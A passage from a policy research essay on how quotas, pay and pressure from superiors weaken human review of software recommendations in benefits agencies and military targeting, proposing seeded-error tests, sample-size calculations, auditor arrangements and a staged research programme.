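Speed targets make retaliation easier to disguise. A reviewer who objects to a recommendation, writes down the reasons and discusses them with a supervisor will close fewer files that week. The manager can then give the reviewer a poor rating for low output without mentioning the objection. Under US federal law, an employee who shows that a report contributed to a punishment can win unless the agency has clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. The output figures could be part of that evidence. An agency that wants reviewers to object should leave contested cases out of their quotas.

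Rosenbacke and colleagues would also hide objectors' names from everyone but the independent supervisor, and assign the job of challenging decisions to people whose pay and promotion don't depend on the result. These are proposals, not existing law. Even with names hidden, everyone in an office of five people may know who objected.

### Penalties that drive errors into hiding

A reviewer who realises on Tuesday that Monday's decision was wrong can still save the claimant's income by speaking up. If the agency punishes the admission with a penalty A, and punishes concealment with a larger penalty C when it finds out, admitting the mistake pays only if

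A < q × C

If concealment has a 2 per cent chance of being detected, the penalty for it has to be more than 50 times the penalty for admission to make admission the better choice. The agency can achieve this much more easily by removing the penalty for admission than by making the penalty for concealment enormous.

Aviation has large programs that protect people who report mistakes. Since the 1970s, NASA has collected reports from pilots and others and removed the names. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Denmark gave air traffic controllers similar protection in 2001, and reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year. A jump that large is hard to explain unless fear had been keeping controllers quiet, though more reports don't prove that flying became safer.

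The case for not blaming people for their mistakes is weaker in a benefits office than in aviation. Pilots are usually on board when their mistakes cause a crash, but neither the reviewer nor the manager loses any income when a payment wrongly stops. A manager could also use a promise of immunity to excuse a caseload that makes mistakes inevitable. Software teams hold blameless incident reviews, but they rarely have to answer to the family of someone who died.

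The better policy is probably to protect people who promptly admit honest mistakes, and to punish those who falsify records, retaliate or knowingly order others to skip checks. Many cases will fall in between. A reviewer who admits to approving forty files unread did so deliberately, but punishing that reviewer would teach others to keep quiet about the quota. The agency should treat the first such report as evidence about the caseload, and save penalties for reviewers who keep skipping checks after they have been given enough time to do them. The agency still owes the claimants their money in every case.

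When people have died, immunity is harder to accept, but honest testimony is also especially valuable. The US Air Force deals with this by investigating serious aircraft crashes twice. Safety investigators can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them. A separate board, which can't see those confidential statements, gathers evidence for legal claims and possible punishment, and its report is public. The Pentagon could do the same after a mistaken strike. The second board couldn't use what people had admitted to the safety investigators, so it would need a log showing who dismissed the alert.

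## Measures, experiments and order of work for a research programme

Little of the evidence on what makes oversight effective comes from high-stakes decisions made with AI. Much of it concerns air traffic controllers, factory auditors in Gujarat and patent examiners. Nobody has shown that these findings apply in a benefits office or a military targeting cell where software recommends a decision and managers want it made quickly.

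### What existing agendas leave out

Researchers on human oversight have mostly asked what the overseer needs. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) reported the ideas from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They ask what people need to monitor an AI system and intervene, when it is reasonable to give someone that job, and how to tell whether oversight works. They mention in one sentence that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, but none of their key questions is about such targets. Their template for documenting oversight has entries for overseers' skills, authority and intentions, but none for what the organisation pays or promotes them for.

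*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly includes motivation in what an effective overseer needs, then concentrates on the user interface. In terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it studies how much the reviewer cares (m) and omits the reward for speed (b).

The auditing literature deals with money more directly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, worry that auditors who want more work from a company will go easy on it. They list other possible sources of payment, including insurers, regulators and industry-wide levies, but find so little evidence on these that they recommend none. They ask for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026. Their proposals are for companies that build the most advanced AI models, so they don't cover a benefits office that uses ordinary matching software.

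Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, warn that a person may become "a passive approver" of what the software recommends, and urge governments to identify what they don't know and commission research. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), from a global commission on military AI, gives guidance to states, armed forces and industry. Its core idea, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), one of whose officers advised the commission, is to build legal and ethical compliance into the institutions around an AI system as well as the system itself. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, come closest to the problem because they name incentive structures among the things that undermine human oversight of targeting, but an army that agreed with them would still need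 to know which incentive to change and by how much.

A programme that accounted for incentives would have to answer at least six questions. One is how to measure how many errors reviewers catch, and the other five depend on that measurement.

### How many errors do reviewers catch at working pace?

A seeded error is a known mistake that researchers place among real or replayed cases to test whether reviewers catch it. Airports have long done this with software that adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After each test, screeners learn that the threat was artificial and whether they caught it, and supervisors get a running record of the results.

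The method has limits even at airports. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests also involved body scanners and searches, so a good score on artificial X-ray images wouldn't have guaranteed a secure checkpoint.

To test whether reviewers catch errors, a benefits agency could copy closed cases with settled answers, give the claimants invented names, and attach a payroll record with the wrong date of birth to some of the copies. Reviewers would see these cases in their normal queue while working through their usual 100 files a day. The payment system would have to intercept each test case after the reviewer's decision, so that a missed error never led to a letter or a stopped payment. The agency should also add staff time for the extra files so that the test doesn't take attention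 away from real claimants.

The obvious measure is the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch, but a reviewer could catch all of them by rejecting everything. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat monitoring as a signal detection problem. The usual measure of how well someone can tell errors from correct cases is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of errors the reviewer catches, F is the share of correct recommendations the reviewer rejects, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Suppose reviewers catch 70 per cent of errors and reject 10 per cent of correct recommendations before a training course, and 90 per cent and 30 per cent after it. In both cases d′ is about 1.8, so the course has made them more suspicious but no better at telling errors from correct recommendations. An agency might still prefer the suspicious reviewers if a wrongly stopped payment does far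 more harm than a delayed one.

Whoever writes the seeded errors can make the test too easy. Outsiders should write them, based on mistakes found by reworking a random sample of closed cases. If they used mistakes from successful appeals instead, the test would contain only the kinds of mistake that claimants notice.

Seeding also makes errors more common, and therefore easier to catch. If 2 per cent of recommendations are already wrong and researchers seed errors in another 2 per cent, the reviewer sees about twice as many errors as usual. Researchers could vary the seeding rate from week to week to estimate how much this raises the measured detection rate.

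The test should run for months. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that as people accumulate satisfactory experiences with a system, they come to rely on it more than it deserves, a gap they call "calibration debt". They propose this as a framework and report no measurements of their own. If they are right, a reviewer will perform better in the first week with new software than in the tenth month.

If reviewers caught 90 per cent of seeded errors at 24 files a day but only 60 per cent at 100, the agency would have evidence for a limit on caseloads. Naito's capacity condition can't provide that evidence until someone calibrates it. If reviewers caught 60 per cent at either pace, extra time wouldn't help, and the agency should stop counting human review as a safeguard against that kind of error. Either result would need an expiry date, because a detection rate measured with one version of the software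 is weak evidence of the rate with the next. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse when the conditions behind them change.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose researchers expect reviewers with a light caseload to catch 90 per cent of seeded errors and reviewers with a heavy one to catch 70 per cent. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large (called 80 per cent power), and they accept a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference when there is none. With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.7 and an average p of 0.8, each group needs

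n = [1.96·√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

which comes to about 62 seeded errors. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power.

The formula treats every seeded error as a separate piece of evidence. But a careful reviewer will catch most of them and a careless one will miss most of them, so ten results from one person tell us less than ten results from ten people. If each reviewer sees k seeded errors and the results within a reviewer have a correlation of ρ, the number has to grow by a factor of

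1 + (k − 1)·ρ

With ten seeded errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and each group needs about 118 seeded errors, so twelve reviewers per group would be enough. If one file in 50 contains a seeded error, reviewers with 100 files a day would see all ten in a week, and reviewers with 24 files a day would need about a month. Giving each reviewer only five seeded errors would cut the total to about 87 per group but require 18 reviewers per group.

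Ignoring this correlation can produce a false discovery. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, planted defects in computer code and compared ways of getting AI models to find them. One method found the defect in 22 of 24 attempts and another in 14 of 24. If the attempts are treated as independent, the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.017). But the 24 attempts covered only eight cases, three attempts each, and a method often found the defect on all three or on none. When Kwon counted by case, p rose to 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Kwon estimates that a proper test would need 12 to 25 cases, and that more attempts at the same eight wouldn't help.

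Trials that change the rules for whole offices can easily have too few offices to detect an effect. If researchers assign three of six offices to a new quota, there are 20 ways to divide them. Even if all three offices with the new quota do better than the other three, a split that complete, in either direction, would arise by chance in 2 of the 20 divisions, or 10 per cent. No effect, however large, could therefore reach the 5 per cent level in a test that compares only the offices' rankings. With four offices on each side there are 70 divisions, and the figure falls to 2.9 per cent.

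Showing that errors are very rare takes far more cases. If an auditor reworks n random cases and finds no errors, the highest error rate p that is still plausible at the 95 per cent level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

so p is about 3/n. An agency with no errors in 100 cases can therefore claim only that its error rate is probably below 3 per cent. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 cases without a single error. At 20 minutes each, reworking them would take 10,000 hours, nearly six years of work for one person.

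There may never be enough cases to show from the record alone that lethal decisions have a very low error rate. Even if US and Israeli forces had properly verified all of the roughly 13,000 targets they struck in the first month of the war with Iran, the record would have shown only that the error rate was below about 1 in 4,300. Even that claim would be too strong, because mistakes that come from the same outdated database occur in clusters. An armed force that promises near-perfect targeting will have to support that promise mainly with the design of its checks, as aircraft engineers do.

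### Which changes in pay, quota or time restore detection?

An agency deciding what to change first needs to know the separate effects of time and rewards. The patent study varied examiners' time but not their rewards, and the software company that set out to double its output gave everyone the same target at once.

Researchers could vary three things in replayed cases:

- whether reviewers earn a bonus for each closed file or a flat wage with the same average
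- whether missing a daily minimum brings a warning
- whether the caseload leaves 5 minutes or 20 for each file

This gives eight combinations. With three reviewers in each and ten seeded errors per reviewer, 24 people would produce 240 results. Because half the reviewers would have the bonus, all 240 results would count towards the comparison of bonus with no bonus. The same goes for the warning and the caseload.

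Testing the changes together reduces the number of reviewers needed only if each change has roughly the same effect regardless of the others. But abolishing the bonus, for example, might help only when the caseload is also light. Detecting that kind of dependence takes roughly four times as many results as detecting an effect of the same size from a single change, so a serious study would need about 100 reviewers.

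The outcome is the share of seeded errors caught, reported alongside the false rejections and the number of files closed. If removing the bonus restores detection at the same caseload, the agency can fix the problem at almost no cost. If only the lighter caseload restores it, the agency has to hire more reviewers or flag fewer people.

A day of replayed cases can't reproduce the fear of losing a promotion, which may be one reason why Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect from paying reviewers for accuracy. Replays are therefore better for ruling out changes than for determining how large their effects will be. The two or three changes that look most promising should be tested in real offices, with real pay.

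### Which gates survive pressure from superiors?

A check that works when staff have time may fail when a commander is waiting. Researchers could test this in a military exercise by giving staff a list of invented targets, 20 of which have outdated images. Some teams would get an alert that they can dismiss. Others would get a block that lifts only when someone outside the chain of command gives a written reason, and the rest would get a block that only a recent image can lift. At random times, the officer playing the commander would demand the list in half the planned time.

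The experiment should measure how many of the 20 outdated records reach the strike list with and without the demand, and whether each got there through a waiver, a bypass or an analyst who confirmed the image without looking at it. Suppose the alert stops 18 of the 20 on a normal day and 6 under pressure, while the block requiring a recent image stops 18 and 17 respectively. That would be a good reason to replace the alert, at least for buildings. The researchers should also record how long each gate delays attacks on genuine targets. If the strict block lets half of the mobile launchers escape, commanders will want to remove it and would have a reasonable argument for doing so.

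Pressure can also gradually change a gate's conditions. In a civilian agency, researchers could log every change, with its date and who requested it, and count how many gates are still in force unaltered after a year. If most changes came in the weeks before a performance deadline, that would be strong evidence that the performance target was weakening the gates.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined the Pentagon's process for buying software, using an AI targeting system as a test case. The department has plenty of guidance on responsible AI, but its instruction for this process has no fixed mechanism for checking that human oversight is technically possible before a programme moves from planning to execution. There ought to be a gate at that point, and the pressure test could be the condition for passing it, so that a programme couldn't proceed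 until its checks had held in an exercise.

### Which auditor arrangements yield true reports?

The Gujarat experiment changed auditors' selection, pay and supervision together. An agency that can't afford the whole package needs to know which parts matter.

A follow-up could divide benefits offices into four groups. In two groups, an outside body would assign and pay the auditor, and in the other two the office would hire its own. One group in each pair would face regular independent back-checks. The outcome would be the share of errors found by back-checkers that the auditor had also reported. Researchers would measure this in the groups without regular back-checks by rechecking a sample of their cases at the end, without warning the auditors. If outside assignment alone produced honest reports, agencies could avoid most of the cost of back-checking. If it made little difference without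 back-checks, laws that only require an "independent" auditor would be inadequate.

Such a trial would also show what independence means in practice. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading auditors of AI agents from 0 to 3 on each of three things: their incentives, the components they share with the system they audit, and how strong an adversary their evidence could withstand. A weakest-link rule combines the grades, so an AI auditor whose owner has nothing to gain from the result still scores badly if it runs on the audited company's servers. The paper contrasts this with a 2026 British government toolkit that refers to testing by people "independent from the AI project team" without specifying how independent. The grades are plausible, but useful only if auditors with higher grades report more of the errors that back-checkers find.

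Brundage and colleagues think insurers could be good funders of oversight because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. That seems right for harms that lead to claims. But an insurer has little reason to pay to find cases where benefits were wrongly stopped and nobody contested it, since finding them could only increase what it owes.

The question of who should pay auditors would be hard to settle with AI developers themselves. Only six companies signed the White House accord and, as with six offices, assigning three to each kind of auditor could not produce a result significant at the 5 per cent level. Unless each company changed auditors several times, the evidence will have to come from fields with hundreds of organisations to audit.

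### Do consequences reach the people who set targets?

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who is most exposed to AI risks and who is most responsible for dealing with them. The experts considered users and the public most exposed, and developers and governments most responsible. Saeri and colleagues conclude that incentives are misaligned. The survey covers opinion about AI in general, so it can't show what happens inside a particular agency after a mistake.

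Researchers could take 100 serious errors confirmed by audits and follow each for a year. They would record whether the claimant got the money back, whether the reviewer faced discipline or retraining, whether the agency changed the caseload or matching rule, and whether the official who had set the target faced any consequences. If that official faced none in any of the 100 cases, researchers could use the rule of 3/n to estimate that the rate of such consequences was below about 3 per cent. An agency with that record couldn't credibly say that internal discipline keeps its managers careful, and an outside body would need the power to impose consequences on them.

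To test one inexpensive remedy, researchers could randomly assign audit reports to two formats. Half would describe the errors and name the reviewers, as usual. The other half would also give the reviewers' caseload and name the official who set it. If caseloads fell more after the second kind of report, auditors should write all their reports that way. Named officials might also respond by attacking the auditor or hiding the caseload figures, so researchers should look for both.

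### Which findings transfer to lethal use?

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a decision support system used in military targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they were strongly averse to the algorithm's advice, especially when an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. Many critics fear the opposite, automation bias, and most of the experiments on doctors, pilots and programmers found it. Features that explained the AI's advice reduced the soldiers' aversion. This could be useful when the advice is good, but a benefits agency and an air force might need opposite remedies.

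The result doesn't contradict the officers who said they spent 20 seconds on each target in Gaza, because people in an experiment don't have a list to finish by a deadline. It would be useful to test whether the aversion persists under a quota. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US military cadets with the general public, also notes that there is little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings.

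To test directly whether civilian findings transfer to military work, researchers would run the same experiment in three settings. Programmers would review code, benefits staff would review payment stops, and military analysts would review target files, all with the same two levels of time pressure and the same share of planted errors. Before the military part, researchers would use the civilian results to make a written prediction for it. They would then measure the gap between that prediction and what the analysts do.

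Small exercises will show only roughly whether results from civilian reviewers apply to military analysts. Suppose a lighter caseload raised the share of errors that benefits reviewers caught by 20 percentage points, and an exercise of the size calculated earlier found the same gain for analysts. The true gain for analysts could still plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 34 points. That would justify giving analysts more time, but not using the benefits figures to set their caseload. If analysts instead caught fewer errors with a lighter caseload, armed forces should stop borrowing civilian rules for that kind of check until they had tested their own.

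### From replayed cases to military exercises

The studies should begin where a mistake costs least and move on only when the earlier work has shown that the measures are sound.

| Stage | Studies | Before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed cases and simulators | Detection at working pace, with different pay, quotas and time | Independent scorers agree on what counts as a caught error, and at least one change improves detection |
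| Staggered changes in civilian agencies | The most promising changes with real pay, auditor arrangements, changes to gates, consequences for managers | The improvement lasts for months and also shows up in random back-checks |
| Military exercises | Gates under pressure from commanders, transfer of civilian findings | Gates hold in several exercises run by different units |

Replays come first partly because researchers make mistakes too, and a programme that discovered a scoring fault only after two years in real offices would have wasted everyone's time. Kwon, for example, discovered that the original human scoring had counted findings in four empty answers. Kwon then rebuilt the scoring method and tested it on 12 invented findings, all of which it correctly rejected.

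In the civilian stage, offices would switch to a lighter quota in random order. Suppose there are 12 offices and two switch every two months. In the sixth month, researchers can compare the offices that have switched with those still waiting, and by the end of the year all of them have the lighter quota. The random order removes a weakness of the study of AI adoption at the software company, where developers chose when to start.

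Experiments in real offices should only reduce the pressure for speed. Raising a quota to see how many more people wrongly lose their income would be indefensible, and researchers can already get that evidence from agencies that raise quotas for their own reasons. If researchers find a wrongly stopped payment, the agency has to restore it at once, even if this spoils the comparison.

Reviewers should know that some of their cases will be tests, but not which ones. Managers should see only office-wide results, because if they saw individual scores, reviewers would have a strong reason to warn one another about test cases.

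Exercises let armed forces test their checks with real staff and commanders but invented targets. Under Hegseth's strategy, most exercises will probably use AI anyway.

No one should seed errors in live lethal decisions at any stage. If no one intercepts a seeded error in a benefits office, an invented person gets a letter, but in a live operation an aircraft could bomb a house. Researchers can still learn from real operations by replaying old target files, measuring how long analysts spent on each, and checking how old the newest image was at the time of approval.

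### Access, secrecy and money

An agency that lets researchers in voluntarily can also withdraw their access. Brundage and colleagues observe the same problem among outside evaluators of AI models, who work on the developer's terms and may avoid awkward findings to keep their access. A legal right to the data would avoid this problem. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers such a right to certain data from the largest online platforms. A similar law for high-stakes decisions could let approved researchers draw random samples of closed cases, with the logs and caseloads, and require the agency to justify any refusal. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, and a court or parliament could do the same when an agency refuses.

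Military secrecy makes this harder but not impossible. Researchers with security clearance could work on exercise records inside the armed forces and publish only totals. Knowing that analysts caught 14 of 20 outdated records, for example, would usually give an enemy little help. Someone independent would have to decide which findings are too sensitive to publish, because people tend to see results that embarrass them as sensitive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has set a small precedent. It read the unredacted version of an AI company's safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. A parliamentary committee could appoint someone with security clearance to do the same for military studies.

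Researchers should register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. Otherwise an agency that dislikes the detection rate can decide afterwards that the study was about processing times. For a secret study, researchers could publish a hash of the plan, the same kind of short fingerprint that protects a decision log, and release the plan years later so that anyone could check that it hadn't been changed. Kwon sealed four predictions before testing the new scoring method, and two were wrong, which is the sort of detail an agency would be tempted to leave out.

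The contract should also prevent the agency from vetoing publication. It should give the agency a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to correct factual errors and identify genuine secrets, and require the published report to include the agency's objections.

Saeri and colleagues disclosed that Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for their expert survey and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the collection, analysis or reporting. There is no sign that the bank's review distorted the study. But in research on incentives, a funder who reviews the design could quietly remove the question about managers' bonuses. A research council fund with mandatory contributions from many agencies and suppliers would be safer than a grant from the agency being studied. The fund should commit money for several years, so that an agency can't end the work by waiting for the next budget.

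### Will the same incentives capture the research?

An agency that rewards speed has good reason to want a study to make its oversight look effective. It could offer its best office for study during its quietest month, press for seeded errors that are easy to catch, and cancel the work if the first results look bad. Defence officials stopped much of the civilian-harm programme without deciding to end it, and a research project would be easier to stop.

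Choosing offices and dates at random, having outsiders write the seeded errors and securing a legal right of access would each make manipulation harder. The programme can also detect manipulation. If reviewers catch 95 per cent of seeded errors but back-checks of real cases keep finding wrongful stops that they approved, the seeded errors were probably too easy or too recognisable. To hide this mismatch, an agency would have to corrupt two groups that don't report to each other.

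Researchers have their own incentives, because they need publications and continued access to the agency, and journals prefer clear effects. Kwon points out that the same data could have produced a paper with significant results if nobody had corrected for the repeated attempts. At least two teams should therefore analyse each important data set, including one that does not want to work with the agency again.

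These protections are weakest in the military, where the department being studied controls clearances, exercises and most records. A legislature could order the studies and appoint the people who run them, but officials could still delay them. Favourable military results would therefore warrant more suspicion than favourable civilian ones, and a military study that embarrassed the people who allowed it would warrant more weight.

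### Why wait for research at all?

For many measures, we already know enough to act, and a call for more research gives agencies an excuse to delay. Nobody needs a trial to justify showing reviewers both dates of birth, telling a claimant about the wages attributed to her, keeping a log that the agency can't secretly rewrite, or letting someone outside the office hear the appeal. These measures are cheap, they can hardly make decisions worse, and people are losing income in the meantime.

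Research matters more when a measure is expensive or might backfire. Cutting caseloads from 100 files to 24 would require about four times as many reviewers if the agency kept flagging the same number of people. A plausible improvement can also leave accuracy unchanged, as the new interface for overseeing AI agents did, and an agency that spent its whole budget on such an interface would have no money left to hire reviewers.

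An agency can introduce a change and study its effects at the same time. Few agencies can change all their offices in the same week, so some offices will have to wait anyway. If the agency draws lots for the order, it can fairly compare the offices that have changed with those still waiting, without adding to the delay.

Lethal decisions are different because the missing evidence is about whether the checks work at all. An armed force that has never tested its reviewers at wartime pace doesn't know whether they would notice a school on the target list. Even before such tests, it can refuse to count their approval as a safeguard and keep buildings with old records off its strike lists until someone has looked at a recent image.
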